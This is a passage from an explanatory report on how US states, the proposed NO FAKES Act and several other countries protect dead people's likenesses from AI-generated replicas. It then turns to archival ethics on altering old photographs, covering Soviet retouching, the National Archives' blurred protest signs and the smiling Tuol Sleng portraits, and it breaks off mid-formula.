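The California exceptions in the table, for news, documentary and satire, apply to the replica clause. The merchandise clause has a broader exemption for plays, books, films and other "expressive works", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. Before 2025 that exemption left a studio largely free to put a computer-generated dead actor into a film, because a film did not count as merchandise. The replica clause closed this gap. Anyone who produces or distributes such a replica without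 the estate's consent is now liable for at least $10,000, according to Perkins Coie, another law firm.

New York's amendment, S. 8391, updated the technology the law covers and also deleted the law's deception test and disclaimer provision. The old wording barred only replicas likely to deceive the public into thinking that the heirs had approved, so a film-maker could avoid liability by putting a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits. A studio now needs consent for a replica of a dead New York actor even if it labels the replica honestly, unless an exception applies.

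New York's exceptions are generous, though. In California and Tennessee, the exception for portraying a person as themselves does not cover someone who means to pass the result off as an authentic recording and succeeds. New York's statute has no such condition. On its face, it allows someone to release a fake confession by a dead New York singer, so long as she appears as herself and the clip involves only "some degree" of fiction. A court might well find that a wholly invented confession goes beyond "some degree".

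Heirs also have trouble holding the websites where clips spread liable. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property law. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state publicity rights. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, decided in 2021 that it can, while the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, limits the exception to federal intellectual property law. A Californian estate may therefore have a good claim against the person who posted a clip but none against the website.

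### The NO FAKES Act

Congress has been considering a national right since 2023. The latest bill, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), is the fourth version, according to the law firm Manatt. Its lead sponsors are Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 and reported an amended text six days later.

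The bill would give every individual, "living or dead", a property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, regardless of domicile or fame. A living person could not sell the right outright, and any licence they granted could last no more than ten years and would have to describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity. Holt's museum could not have relied on a vague, open-ended licence.

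After death the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing "active and authorized public use" of the voice or likeness during the two years before each deadline. Under the amended text, a film or recording that is still on sale counts as use, which makes renewal easy for performers' heirs. The Copyright Office would list each renewal in a public directory.

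The bill would also cover people who died long ago. If someone had been dead for ten years or more when it became law, the heirs would have 90 days from its effective date to register, and would need to show authorised public use of the person's likeness in the two years before enactment. People who died in the 1960s and 1970s could therefore gain a federal right decades after their deaths.

The bill would make people liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public, even if they did not charge for it. An individual would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company that is not an online service at least $25,000. Ordinary users would be liable only if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the replica was unauthorised. The bill exempts replicas in news and public affairs coverage where they are relevant to the subject, documentary and biographical portrayals, commentary,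 scholarship, satire and parody, and fleeting uses. None of these exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas. A documentary or biographical portrayal would also lose its exemption if it created a false impression of being authentic, even if its maker did not intend this, whereas California and Tennessee take intention into account.

A notice that the clip was unauthorised or made with AI would not in itself be a defence. But a clear label might still decide the outcome indirectly, because viewers who know that a historical scene is a reconstruction are under no false impression.

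The bill would make a company liable for offering a product only if the product is designed mainly to imitate particular people, is marketed for that purpose, or has little other commercial use. Sora 2 is a general video model that could depict almost anything, so OpenAI would probably not have been liable merely for offering it. But the bill also places duties on services that host what users upload, and these would apply to OpenAI's app.

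Those duties would start when a right holder sent a notice identifying the clip and stating a good-faith belief that nobody had authorised it and that no exemption applied. The service would then have to take the clip down as soon as "technologically and practically feasible". A site that mainly hosts users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that matched the clip's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. A service that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work.

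The person who posted the clip could send a counter-notice. This option was added in the 2026 version to protect free speech, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. A counter-notice would require far more of the uploader than the original notice requires of the estate. An estate could sign electronically, but the uploader would have to sign on paper in front of a notary, provide an address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake. If the estate had not sued, the service could put the clip back after at least 14 days, but the bill would not require it to.

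The bill would preserve claims over digital replicas that state law already recognized by 2 January 2025. These include claims under the ELVIS Act, as Holland & Knight (2026) confirm, and under California's replica clause, which had taken effect a day earlier. New York's amendment of December 2025 came after that date, so the bill would apparently override its new rules for films and recordings.

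### One free clip under four laws

Suppose Samuel Pruitt, a fictional labour leader famous for his speeches, died in 1968. In 2026 a stranger posts a two-minute clip that looks like newsreel footage, in which Pruitt stands on the courthouse steps and tells strikers to take up arms. Pruitt preached non-violence all his life. The stranger made the clip with a video model, knows that Pruitt's family never agreed to it, and lets viewers think it is real. He charges nothing, runs no advertisements and has nothing to sell.

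If Pruitt lived in California, the merchandise clause would not apply, because the stranger isn't selling or advertising anything. The replica clause could apply, because it requires no sale and protects someone who died in 1968 until 2038. The stranger meant the clip to pass as an authentic recording, and if it does, he can't rely on the exemption for historical portrayals. The family could claim $10,000 without proving any loss, but only if Pruitt's name or face had commercial value when he died. That is easy to show for a national figure but harder for someone known mainly to his own union. The stranger might also argue that a fake newsreel is not an "expressive audiovisual work", a phrase that better fits films and television.

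If Pruitt had lived in New York, his family would have no claim under the statute because he died half a century too early. Even if he had died in 2022, the merchandise clause would not cover a free clip. The replica clause would not cover him either, because he was a politician and did not act, sing, dance or play an instrument. The legislature was worried about dead performers losing work and had no particular reason to consider politicians.

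Tennessee's merchandise clause doesn't help the family, for the same reason that California's doesn't. But Tennessee's replica clause covers anyone who knowingly transmits an unauthorised "voice or likeness" to the public. The statute defines "likeness" as the use of a person's image "for commercial purposes", which seems to exclude a free clip. The definition of "voice" has no such limit and includes simulations. Pruitt's heirs would therefore do best to sue over the soundtrack, and a silent version of the clip might not be covered. Even if they won, Tennessee has no minimum award comparable to California's $10,000, so if the clip made no profit and they lost no licensing fee, they could hope mainly for an order to take it down.

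Under the NO FAKES Act, the family could act wherever Pruitt had lived, if they had registered in time. The historical exemption would not cover the clip because it creates a false impression of authenticity, and the stranger would owe $5,000. People who shared the clip believing it was real would owe nothing if they removed it promptly after learning it was fake.

King's home was in Georgia, so a fake newsreel of him would be judged under the 1982 ruling, which requires that the person using the likeness gain financially. King's estate could stop a company from selling busts of him, but under that ruling it may have no claim against someone who gives away a forged speech, even though the speech could do far more damage to his reputation.

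Renewal rules can favour families that license a dead person's likeness. If Pruitt's children had thought it vulgar to profit from their father and had turned down every request for fifty years, their right would have lapsed through disuse in Tennessee, and under the federal bill they might have no authorised use to show when they tried to register. A family that licensed his image for merchandise would have kept its rights. The Georgia judges thought that a man who kept out of commerce deserved at least as much protection as one who did not, but these rules give him less. California's fixed term avoids the problem.

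### The First Amendment objections

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech, and a free clip about a historical figure gets stronger protection than an advertisement. The Supreme Court has decided only one case on the right of publicity, in 1977, when it let a human cannonball sue a television station for broadcasting his entire act. That case was about losing the income from his own performance, but the stranger has not taken a performance from Pruitt, who never gave the speech.

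Speech does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim to have received a military medal. Several justices thought the government could have answered the lie with the truth, for example by publishing a list of recipients. States can still punish lies that cause specific harms, as fraud does. A fake that starts a riot or swings a vote seems closer to that kind of lie than a false boast does, but courts have been cautious about restricting such fakes too. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds.

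An inheritable property right also protects the public poorly from deception because, like OpenAI's opt-out, it lets only the heirs object. Pruitt's heirs could even use it, in effect, to censor a critic's honest reconstruction.

The NO FAKES Act has exemptions that cover most of what historians, journalists and satirists do, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubts that they would work in practice. *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026) argues that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress, and the foundation signed a letter asking the committee not to advance it in that form. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) calls the bill another layer of internet censorship that misses the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

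The bill's text gives these critics good reason to worry. A platform that received a notice about a satirical clip of Pruitt would have to decide whether a court would call it satire. It would face no penalty under the bill for removing the clip, but could owe $25,000 or more if it kept the clip and a court found that it wasn't satire. The bill limits this liability for a platform that reasonably believed a clip was not a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed it was satire. Estates would face some risk too. Anyone who sent a notice without considering the exemptions in good faith could owe at least $25,000, though a small creator would have to go to a notary and then to court to collect it.

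Several senators who voted for the bill raised similar concerns. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, a consultancy's account of the committee meeting, lists the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt as worried about the First Amendment, and the Democrat Alex Padilla as concerned about the burden on platforms. The sponsors agreed to keep working on the text before a vote of the full Senate. On 30 September 2026 Blackburn tried to move the bill on the Senate floor and Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

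## How do other countries protect the dead?

Few countries outside the United States treat a famous person's likeness mainly as property. German and Chinese law protects the dead person's dignity, while French courts protect living relatives. Britain and India have no general right that survives death, although families there may occasionally be able to sue on other grounds. A newer approach is a right over realistic digital imitations that lasts for 50 years after death. Cyprus has made it law, and the Danish government has put a bill to parliament.

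These ideas lead to different results in court. A German family can stop a fake even if it makes no money, which many American heirs cannot do. A French family can object only if the fake hurts them personally.

### Germany: dignity without a fixed term

Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto* (1936) follows an ambitious actor who makes his career under the Nazis. Readers recognised the actor as Gustaf Gründgens, who had once been married to Mann's sister and had run the state theatre in Berlin under Hermann Göring's patronage. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son sued the publisher of a West German edition, and the courts banned the book.

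Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the ban in 1971. It held that only living people have the constitutional right to the free development of their personality, but that the state's duty to protect human dignity, under the constitution's first article, continues after a person's death. The judges split three to three over whether the ban violated artistic freedom, and the tie left the ban in place.

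Mann had ended the novel with a note that its characters were types, not portraits, but the courts still ruled against the book. They objected that he had combined recognisable facts of Gründgens' life with discreditable episodes he had invented, and that readers could not tell them apart. A generated video can mix fact and invention in the same way, and a German court could stop it even if its maker never claimed it was genuine. But relatives have to show something like a gross distortion of the person's life, and a merely tasteless portrayal is usually not enough.

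Germany's protection of the dead has no fixed end. In the *Mephisto* case the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, reasoned that the need for protection shrinks as memory of the person fades. Another publisher released the banned novel in 1981, nobody stopped it, and it became a bestseller. But the painter Emil Nolde, who died in 1956, was still protected in 1989, when the court let the foundation that looks after his work have forged signatures removed from watercolours he had not painted. That dispute resembles one over a digital replica, since the forger had attributed to Nolde something he never made.

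In Germany, relatives can generally get an order to stop a publication, but not compensation for the insult. Helmut Kohl, the former chancellor, won a million euros in April 2017 over a book that quoted him without permission. He died that June, before the award was final, and the courts ruled that his widow could not collect it.

Heirs can claim money for commercial uses. After Marlene Dietrich died in 1992, the producer of a musical about her licensed her name and picture for a special-edition car and souvenirs, and her daughter sued. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that the commercial part of the personality right passes to the heirs, but that they must exercise it in line with the dead person's express or presumed wishes. American publicity statutes generally lack this limit. If Marian Holt, the invented senator, had been German, her heirs would have a weak legal basis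 for licensing a video of her recanting.

Germany has had a separate law on pictures since 1907. It followed an incident in 1898, when two photographers broke into the room where Otto von Bismarck lay dead and photographed the body, exposing a gap in the law. For ten years after a person's death, the statute requires the closest relatives' consent to publish that person's picture. An exception for pictures from contemporary history covers many images of public figures. In 2006, in a case about the actor Klaus Kinski, the Federal Court of Justice applied the same ten-year limit to heirs' right to control commercial use of a dead person's identity. Advertisers have therefore been free to use Marlene Dietrich's face since 2002, ten years after her death, but a video that debased her might still be unlawful.

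### China: relatives and prosecutors

Article 994 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and remains. The spouse, children and parents may sue over any infringement, commercial or not. Other close relatives may sue only if there is no spouse or child and the parents are dead. The article sets no fixed term, so protection lasts until the last close relative dies. Close relatives include no descendants beyond grandchildren. Other articles bar people from using information technology to forge someone's likeness and extend the rules on likeness to voices.

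In China, a 2018 law lets prosecutors sue over insults to people whom the state honours as "heroes and martyrs" if no relative does. This gives officials a say in which accounts of the past are treated as false. In 2016, before that law, a Beijing court ordered the writer and editor Hong Zhenkuai to apologise for articles that questioned details of a famous wartime story, in which five soldiers leapt from a cliff in 1941 rather than surrender. The sons of two of the soldiers had sued him. A law against falsehoods about the dead can also protect a doubtful story from historians' scrutiny.

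### France: the survivors' own claim

In France, a person's rights to privacy and to their own image end at death and do not pass to heirs, but relatives have a claim of their own. In 2009 a French magazine printed a photograph of a young man named Ilan Halimi in captivity, taken by the kidnappers who tortured and killed him. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled in 2010 that relatives may object to the use of a dead person's picture if it offends the person's memory or the respect due to the dead, and they suffer personally as a result.

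By similar reasoning, the press law of 1881 makes defaming a dead person an offence only if the author meant to harm the honour or reputation of living heirs or a living spouse. If Holt had been French, her widower could probably have sued over the hospital clip. But if he had died and her children had made the clip, there might have been nobody left who could sue.

Relatives of historical figures have a weaker case. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against most European states, accepts that an attack on a dead person's reputation can affect the family's private life. But in 2014 it rejected a complaint by Stalin's grandson about newspaper articles on Stalin's crimes, reasoning that historical figures inevitably remain open to public scrutiny.

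France has also amended its criminal code to cover AI-generated images and speech. According to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), the amendment applies when the person depicted did not consent and the content is neither obviously artificial nor labelled as such. A court would have to decide whether the amendment covers someone who died before the content was made.

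### Britain and India: no inherited right

English law has no general right to one's own image, and nobody can sue for libel on behalf of the dead. Living celebrities can sometimes stop traders from falsely suggesting an endorsement. Families and companies mostly have to rely on copyright or a contract to protect a dead person's image.

Peter Cushing, who played Tarkin in the first *Star Wars* film, died in 1994. Lucasfilm, which Disney owns, recreated him for *Rogue One* (2016) by placing a computer-generated copy of his face over another actor's performance. Tyburn Film Productions sued companies in the Disney group, arguing that they had been unjustly enriched at its expense. It said Cushing had promised in 1993, in connection with a film it was planning, that nobody would recreate him with special effects without its consent. It did not claim to own his face. The companies replied that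 they already had the necessary rights and had paid Cushing's estate about $37,000. In September 2024 a High Court judge refused to dismiss the claim without a trial, partly because the law in this area was still developing.

Whether or not such a claim can succeed, it protects a company that got the actor's signature in 1993. The actor's estate had accepted payment and was not the one making the claim. If an actor had signed nothing, there would be even less basis for a claim.

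By 30 November 2026, Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet, Ian McKellen and others had signed an open letter from the actors' union Equity, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026). The letter urges the UK government to introduce "personality rights" against unauthorised AI deepfakes. Such rights would help the dead only if Parliament made them last beyond death.

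Indian courts have granted living film stars broad orders against AI imitations but have been much less generous to heirs. In 2021 the niece of Jayalalithaa, a film star who became chief minister of Tamil Nadu, asked the Madras High Court to stop dramas about her aunt's life. The court refused, holding that the privacy and reputation a person earns in life end with their death. In 2023, when the father of the actor Sushant Singh Rajput tried to stop a film based on his son's life and death, the Delhi High Court similarly held that Rajput's rights to privacy, publicity and personality could not be inherited. These rulings do not bind high courts in other states.

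Defaming a dead person is a crime in India if the statement would have harmed their reputation in life and the speaker meant to hurt their family's feelings. In 2015 India's Supreme Court also let an obscenity case proceed against a poet who had attributed vulgar words to Gandhi, even though nobody thought Gandhi had really said them. It held that courts should apply the usual obscenity test more strictly when a writer attributes such words to a historically respected figure.

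### Denmark's draft

A recognisable face or voice can count as personal data, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to the dead and leaves the matter to member states. Denmark applies its data protection rules for ten years after death. It also punishes defamation of people who died within the past 20 years and, in serious cases, of people who died earlier.

In June 2025 the Danish government and six other parties agreed to add protection against digital imitations to the Copyright Act. The first draft, the Danish parliament's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, was planned to take effect on 31 March 2026. Its main provision, section 73a, bars people from sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's physical characteristics, such as their face or voice, with the public without that person's consent. This protection lasts until 50 years after the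 year of death. It does not cover imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Section 65a gives performers a similar right over imitations of their performances for the same term.

Denmark notified the EU of a revised *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* on 31 October 2025, according to the *Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025) from its culture ministry (Kulturministeriet). The revision moved the start date to 1 July 2026 and allowed journalists to reproduce an imitation already in circulation when a news story requires it.

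The ministry's notes to the revised text define "realistic" as likely to be confused with a real depiction of the person. A painted portrait or a replica with neon green skin and pink eyes would fall outside the rule, as would a clearly labeled video, normally. The right applies to free clips as well as commercial ones, and to people who share a fake by mistake. It does not apply to private showings, such as a video played at a party.

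A breach of section 73a would carry no fine or prison sentence, but a court could order the clip's removal, and the victim could seek compensation under general law. The main aim is to get clips off platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online services handle illegal content, anyone may report a clip but must explain why it is illegal, and section 73a would supply the reason. A historian who spotted a fake Holt could report it without being her heir, and under the draft the uploader would have to prove consent.

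The ministry gave three reasons for the 50-year term. It said that a replica made soon after a death may offend surviving relatives, that permanent protection would restrict expression too much, and that fifty years would be enough to stop a replica from doing significant damage to "the historical narrative". The last reason is unusual in a likeness law and is the weakest of the three. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr died in 1962, so his protection would have run out at the end of 2012. Historians still argue about what he and the German physicist Werner Heisenberg said to each other in occupied Copenhagen in 1941, and a fake recording of Bohr's account could badly confuse that argument. Yet under the draft, a minor television presenter who died last year would be protected until the 2070s.

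The draft also has no general exception for history. The ministry's notes describe the exempt forms, such as caricature and satire, as clear expressions of humour, entertainment or ridicule, so a serious documentary would not qualify. A film-maker who wanted a realistic replica of someone who died in 1990 would need consent or a label clear enough to prevent confusion. That seems a reasonable requirement for the sake of accuracy, but section 73a does not say who can consent for the dead. The performers' provision refers to the inheritance rules in the Copyright Act, while section 73a mentions only the consent of "the person being imitated", who may have been dead for decades.

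The European Commission sent its comments on Denmark's proposal on 3 February 2026. According to COMMUNIA's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes*, the Commission thought copyright was the wrong instrument, because copyright exists to support markets in creative work and a face is not a creative work. It invited Denmark to consider other laws for protecting personal characteristics. It also found that the draft did not define imitation of a performance, and that the term of protection for performers broke EU law, which counts 50 years from the performance, not the performer's death. The Commission worried that platforms would have to filter uploads for imitations of performances, and that a label required by the EU's AI Act could remove the confusion on which the Danish protection depends. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for a larger public domain, had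 raised several of the same points and wants a general personality right instead.

These objections are mostly about the legal route. Only the one about the performers' term directly concerns the dead, and it does not challenge the 50-year term in section 73a. The point about labels matters more to the person imitated than to the historical record.

Both planned start dates passed without a law. On 8 October 2026, Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill that keeps a general right for everyone and an additional one for performers, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill still allows satire, except when it is seriously dangerous misinformation, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). It needs parliament's approval, and Stampe hopes it will take effect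 around the turn of the year, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

Satire remains the hardest part to regulate. Stampe found it invasive to see a picture of herself turned into a talking video, even with a satire label, but she accepts that courts will have to draw the line. The think tank Justitia had already warned that Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation", and a member of parliament raised this concern with the minister in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*.

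### Cyprus gets there first

Cyprus modelled its law on the Danish draft and passed it before Denmark passed its own. In March 2026 its parliament amended the copyright law without public consultation or parliamentary debate, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. Section 50 bars people from publicly sharing a deepfake of a person's body, voice, or biometric or behavioural features without express consent. This protection lasts for 50 years after death. Section 49 covers performances. Cyprus had no earlier statute that specifically protected elements of personality.

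The Cypriot law is harsher than the Danish draft in one respect, because it adds criminal penalties to civil claims. It may also be stricter about labels. It uses the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, which covers AI-made or AI-altered content that would falsely appear genuine. The Act also requires people to label deepfakes, which implies that a labelled one is still a deepfake. If so, a label that would usually be enough in Denmark might not be enough in Cyprus. However, a forger who used only ordinary editing software could escape the Cypriot rule but not the Danish one.

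Section 50 exempts satire, parody, caricature, and political or social criticism unless they amount to disinformation that creates a serious risk to others. A Wolters Kluwer article discusses whether a satirical deepfake of a minister is disinformation because it shows something untrue, or protected criticism because the joke depends on its being untrue. It recommends removing protection only when the clip is materially misleading and the risk is concrete, with an especially high threshold for political criticism.

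The law barely covers what happens after a death. It does not specify whether anyone can license or transfer the right, and Wolters Kluwer warns that an estate could license a dead celebrity's image in ways the person never authorised. German courts addressed that problem in the Dietrich case by binding heirs to the dead person's wishes. The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz objects to the whole approach. He argues that intellectual property exists to be traded, so using it here makes deepfakes "a new licensing opportunity". The idea has still spread to the Netherlands, where Rosemarijn Dral, a member of parliament, has proposed her own legislation. *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (Visser, 2026) compares her proposal with the Danish text.

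### One video, many countries

| | Basis | Term after death | Who may sue | History and satire | Is a free fake caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Dignity, plus a commercial right for heirs | Dignity: no fixed end, fading with memory. Pictures and commercial use: ten years | Close relatives or someone the dead person chose. Heirs for commercial use | Courts weigh artistic freedom. Exception for pictures from contemporary history | Yes, if it grossly distorts the person's life |
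| China | Personality interests of the dead | As long as close relatives live | Spouse, children and parents, then other close relatives. Prosecutors for "heroes and martyrs" | Reasonable use for research, teaching and news. No express exception for satire | Yes |
| France | Survivors' own feelings and reputation | As long as affected relatives live | Relatives who suffer personally | Courts weigh free expression | Yes, if it hurts them |
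| United Kingdom | No general right, only contract and copyright | None | Whoever holds the contract or copyright | None needed | Usually not |
| India | No inherited right, according to two high courts. Criminal defamation | None fixed for defamation | Relatives, through a criminal complaint | Exceptions to defamation, such as fair comment on public conduct | Only if meant to hurt the family |
| Denmark (2025 draft) | Right over realistic digital imitations | 50 years | Unclear for people who were not performers | Satire and criticism exempt, unless dangerous misinformation. News reporting exempt. No general exception for history | Yes |
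| Cyprus | Right over deepfakes | 50 years | Not settled by the law | Satire, parody and criticism exempt, unless dangerous disinformation | Yes |

Suppose each of these countries had its own Marian Holt, who died in 2012, and a stranger posted the same free clip of her recanting in hospital. The clip would be unlawful in Cyprus until 2062, and also in Denmark if the bill passes with the term in the draft. In Germany the ten-year rule on pictures would have expired, but her relatives could argue that the clip grossly distorts her life's work. In China her family could sue over her likeness and reputation, and in France her widower could sue over his own distress. In India her family would need to show that the stranger meant to hurt them, and in Britain they would probably have no claim.

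A company that offers a video app in all these places could apply the strictest rule everywhere, but the strictest rules do not all protect the same thing. If it followed Chinese law worldwide, a student in Toronto might be unable to make a film questioning the story of the five soldiers. If it followed a ban like Cyprus's without the exceptions, it would remove satire that is lawful even in Cyprus.

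The alternative is to block a clip only where it is unlawful, which is how the Danish rules would work. The Star's *Denmark seeks to make it illegal to spread deepfake images* (2025) reports the culture ministry's statement that the rules would apply only in Denmark. In *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, Karttunen expects large platforms to comply by geo-blocking, or hiding content from users in a particular country. A clip of Holt hidden in Copenhagen could stay up in London, where anyone could download it and send it to a Dane. Viewers can also disguise their location. To block by country, the company must also know who is in the clip and when they died, which is easy for a president but hard for a local politician.

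Companies also have to decide where in the process to apply the rules. Section 73a would apply when someone makes a clip available to the public, so a tool that returns a video privately to one user would not obviously break it, although the same company's sharing app might. California's replica clause also covers production. Persona chatbots that only write text fall outside the Danish and Cypriot rights because text does not reproduce a face or voice. German dignity law could still apply to them, since the *Mephisto* case concerned a novel.

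Permission obtained in one country may also not be enough in another. OpenAI's opt-out for Sora dealt with estates, which suits American law. In France, a brother who inherited nothing may have a claim. In Germany, an heir's licence can fail if the dead person would have refused. A company that has paid an American estate for worldwide rights may therefore still lose a lawsuit to a relative in France whom it did not consult.

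## When does changing an old photograph or recording falsify it?

A change to an old photograph or recording falsifies it when someone presents the result as evidence of something the original doesn't support. That depends on what the change removed or invented, and on what viewers know about it. Alteration isn't always wrong. An editor has straightened or cropped almost every old photograph in a book or on a website, or evened out its contrast. An heir's permission to use a dead person's picture doesn't affect whether the picture is still good evidence after it has been altered.

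### How archivists judge a record

Archivists ask separately whether a record is genuine and whether its contents are true. In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), Luciana Duranti defines the two qualities and warns against stressing one at the expense of the other. A record is *reliable* if people can trust it as a statement of fact, which depends on who made it and how carefully. Its *authenticity* depends on what has happened to it since. These questions are based on diplomatics, a method scholars developed in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries to test documents, according to *The Protection of the Integrity of Electronic Records*.

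An authentic record can contain false statements. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, ran a prison in Phnom Penh called Tuol Sleng, where interrogators tortured prisoners until they confessed to spying for the CIA. The thousands of confessions that survive are authentic records of the prison but nearly worthless as evidence of spying. An archivist who "corrected" them would destroy the best evidence of what the interrogators did. An altered record can also be accurate, as when a coloured version of an old photograph gets every colour right but still isn't what the camera recorded.

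Two further ideas, integrity and provenance, help settle whether a record is authentic. A record has *integrity* if nobody has changed it in a way that affects what it conveys. Yellowed paper keeps its integrity, but a letter with one word scraped out may not. Provenance lets someone check a record's authenticity. A certificate that a record is genuine, which Duranti (2001) calls authentication in *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records*, is separate from both and is only as reliable as the examination behind it.

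Archivists' codes of ethics turn these ideas into duties. Under the Society of American Archivists' *SAA Core Values Statement and Code of Ethics*, revised in August 2025, archivists should not willfully alter records "to conceal facts or distort evidence", and should thoroughly document anything they do that may change a record or raise questions about its authenticity. The International Council on Archives adopted its *Code of Ethics for Archivists* at a congress in Beijing in September 1996, according to a Slovene translation, *Kodeks etike za arhiviste* (1997). Under that code, archivists should protect the authenticity of documents while processing, preserving and using them, and resist pressure from any source to manipulate evidence. Neither code bans all changes, because archivists sometimes have to treat a deteriorating document to preserve it.

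### Removing people and words

Soviet retouchers altered photographs for the purpose that the codes forbid. A 1937 photograph shows Stalin beside the Moscow–Volga Canal with Nikolai Yezhov, the head of his secret police. Yezhov fell from power and was shot in 1940, and later versions of the picture show water where he stood. A 1920 photograph shows Lenin addressing soldiers in Moscow, with Leon Trotsky and Lev Kamenev on the steps of the platform. In later versions the steps are empty. A retoucher who removes someone from a photograph has to invent whatever was behind them, so the removal also adds something false.

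The British collector David King spent decades tracking down unretouched prints and published them beside the altered versions in *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997). He could do this only because enough originals had survived. Some Soviet citizens had damaged their own copies out of fear. The artist Alexander Rodchenko inked over the faces of purged officials in a book he had designed.

A much smaller deletion embarrassed the US National Archives in 2019. It had hung a display in an elevator lobby outside an exhibition on women's suffrage. As visitors walked past, a photograph of a 1913 suffrage march changed into one of the 2017 Women's March, taken from the same spot. Staff had blurred words on four of the 2017 signs, including references to female anatomy and the name of Donald Trump, who had become president the day before the march. One of the signs read "God Hates Trump", according to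 CNN's *National Archives apologizes, removes altered photo of 2017 Women’s March*. The 2017 photograph came from Getty Images, and a Getty representative had approved the altered version in 2018, according to the Free Speech Project's *National Archives altered signs critical of Trump in 2017 Women’s March photo*.

Joe Heim, a Washington Post reporter, noticed the blurring in January 2020. The National Archives first said it had wanted to avoid "political controversy", according to BuzzFeed News' *The National Archives Has Apologized For Altering A Photo*, but on 18 January it apologised and removed the display. David Ferriero, the head of the agency, explained in the National Archives' *Accepting Responsibility, Working to Rebuild Your Trust* (2020) that staff had thought the blurring acceptable because the archives had licensed the photograph as a promotional graphic and didn't hold it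 as a record. He now thought an archive must present all materials unaltered, "whether they are ours or not", and said nobody outside the agency had directed the change.

Nothing was lost, because Getty still had the original. But the march was largely a protest against Trump, and visitors saw a version with fewer references to him. The American Historical Association objected that the archives had shown an altered document as if it were unaltered, with no note to explain the changes. A note might have been enough in a newspaper, where readers are used to blurred words. Ferriero's stricter rule makes sense for an archive, because visitors expect to see unaltered documents.

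### Smiles at Tuol Sleng

Photographers at Tuol Sleng took portraits of prisoners as they arrived. The prison held well over ten thousand people, and only a handful survived. In April 2021 Vice published an interview with Matt Loughrey, an Irish artist who had coloured some of the portraits. Readers who compared his versions with the originals found that he had also changed several faces so that frightened or blank-looking prisoners appeared to smile. In the interview, Loughrey had suggested that the prisoners smiled out of nervousness.

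Relatives of the dead were appalled, and one family said the article had also misidentified a prisoner. Cambodia's culture ministry demanded that the pictures be removed and threatened legal action. Vice withdrew the article within days and acknowledged that Loughrey had manipulated the photographs "beyond colorization".

The portraits matter as evidence mainly because they are among the few traces of how these people's faces looked when their captors took them in, and the added smiles changed that. The museum at Tuol Sleng still has the originals, so historians lost nothing, but readers were worse off. The label honestly disclosed the added colour, which probably made this worse, because people who are told about one change tend to assume it is the only one. To be useful, a label has to list every change.

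### One photograph, seven changes

Suppose a newspaper photographed Samuel Pruitt, the invented labour leader, speaking to strikers from the courthouse steps in 1934. One black-and-white print survives, scratched and missing a corner, and a library scans it. As long as the library keeps the print and an untouched scan, anyone can undo later changes to the image. *The University of Virginia AI Protocol*, from the University of Virginia Library, borrows this idea from conservators, who try to do nothing they can't later undo. But most people will see only a copy, so it matters how much of the original they could recover from the copy alone.

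When an editor cleans a scanned photograph, the software covers each scratch with a guess based on the pixels around it. This usually does no harm, since the scratch was damage to the print and not part of the scene. But the editor has to decide which marks are damage. A white speck above the crowd may be dust or a stone somebody threw, and people who see only the cleaned copy won't know the speck was there. Removing even a small detail can change a picture's meaning. In 1945 the Soviet photographer Yevgeny Khaldei scratched a watch out of his picture of soldiers raising a flag over the Reichstag, because a soldier with a watch on each wrist looked like a looter.

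Next, to fit the picture on a page, the editor crops out the left side, where four policemen with rifles are standing. Every remaining pixel comes from the camera, but strikers who were facing armed men now seem to be enjoying a speech, and the policemen can't be recovered from the cropped copy.

Colouring comes third. Black-and-white film records brightness and discards hue, so many colours end up as the same grey. One common formula for turning colour into grey is

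grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue,

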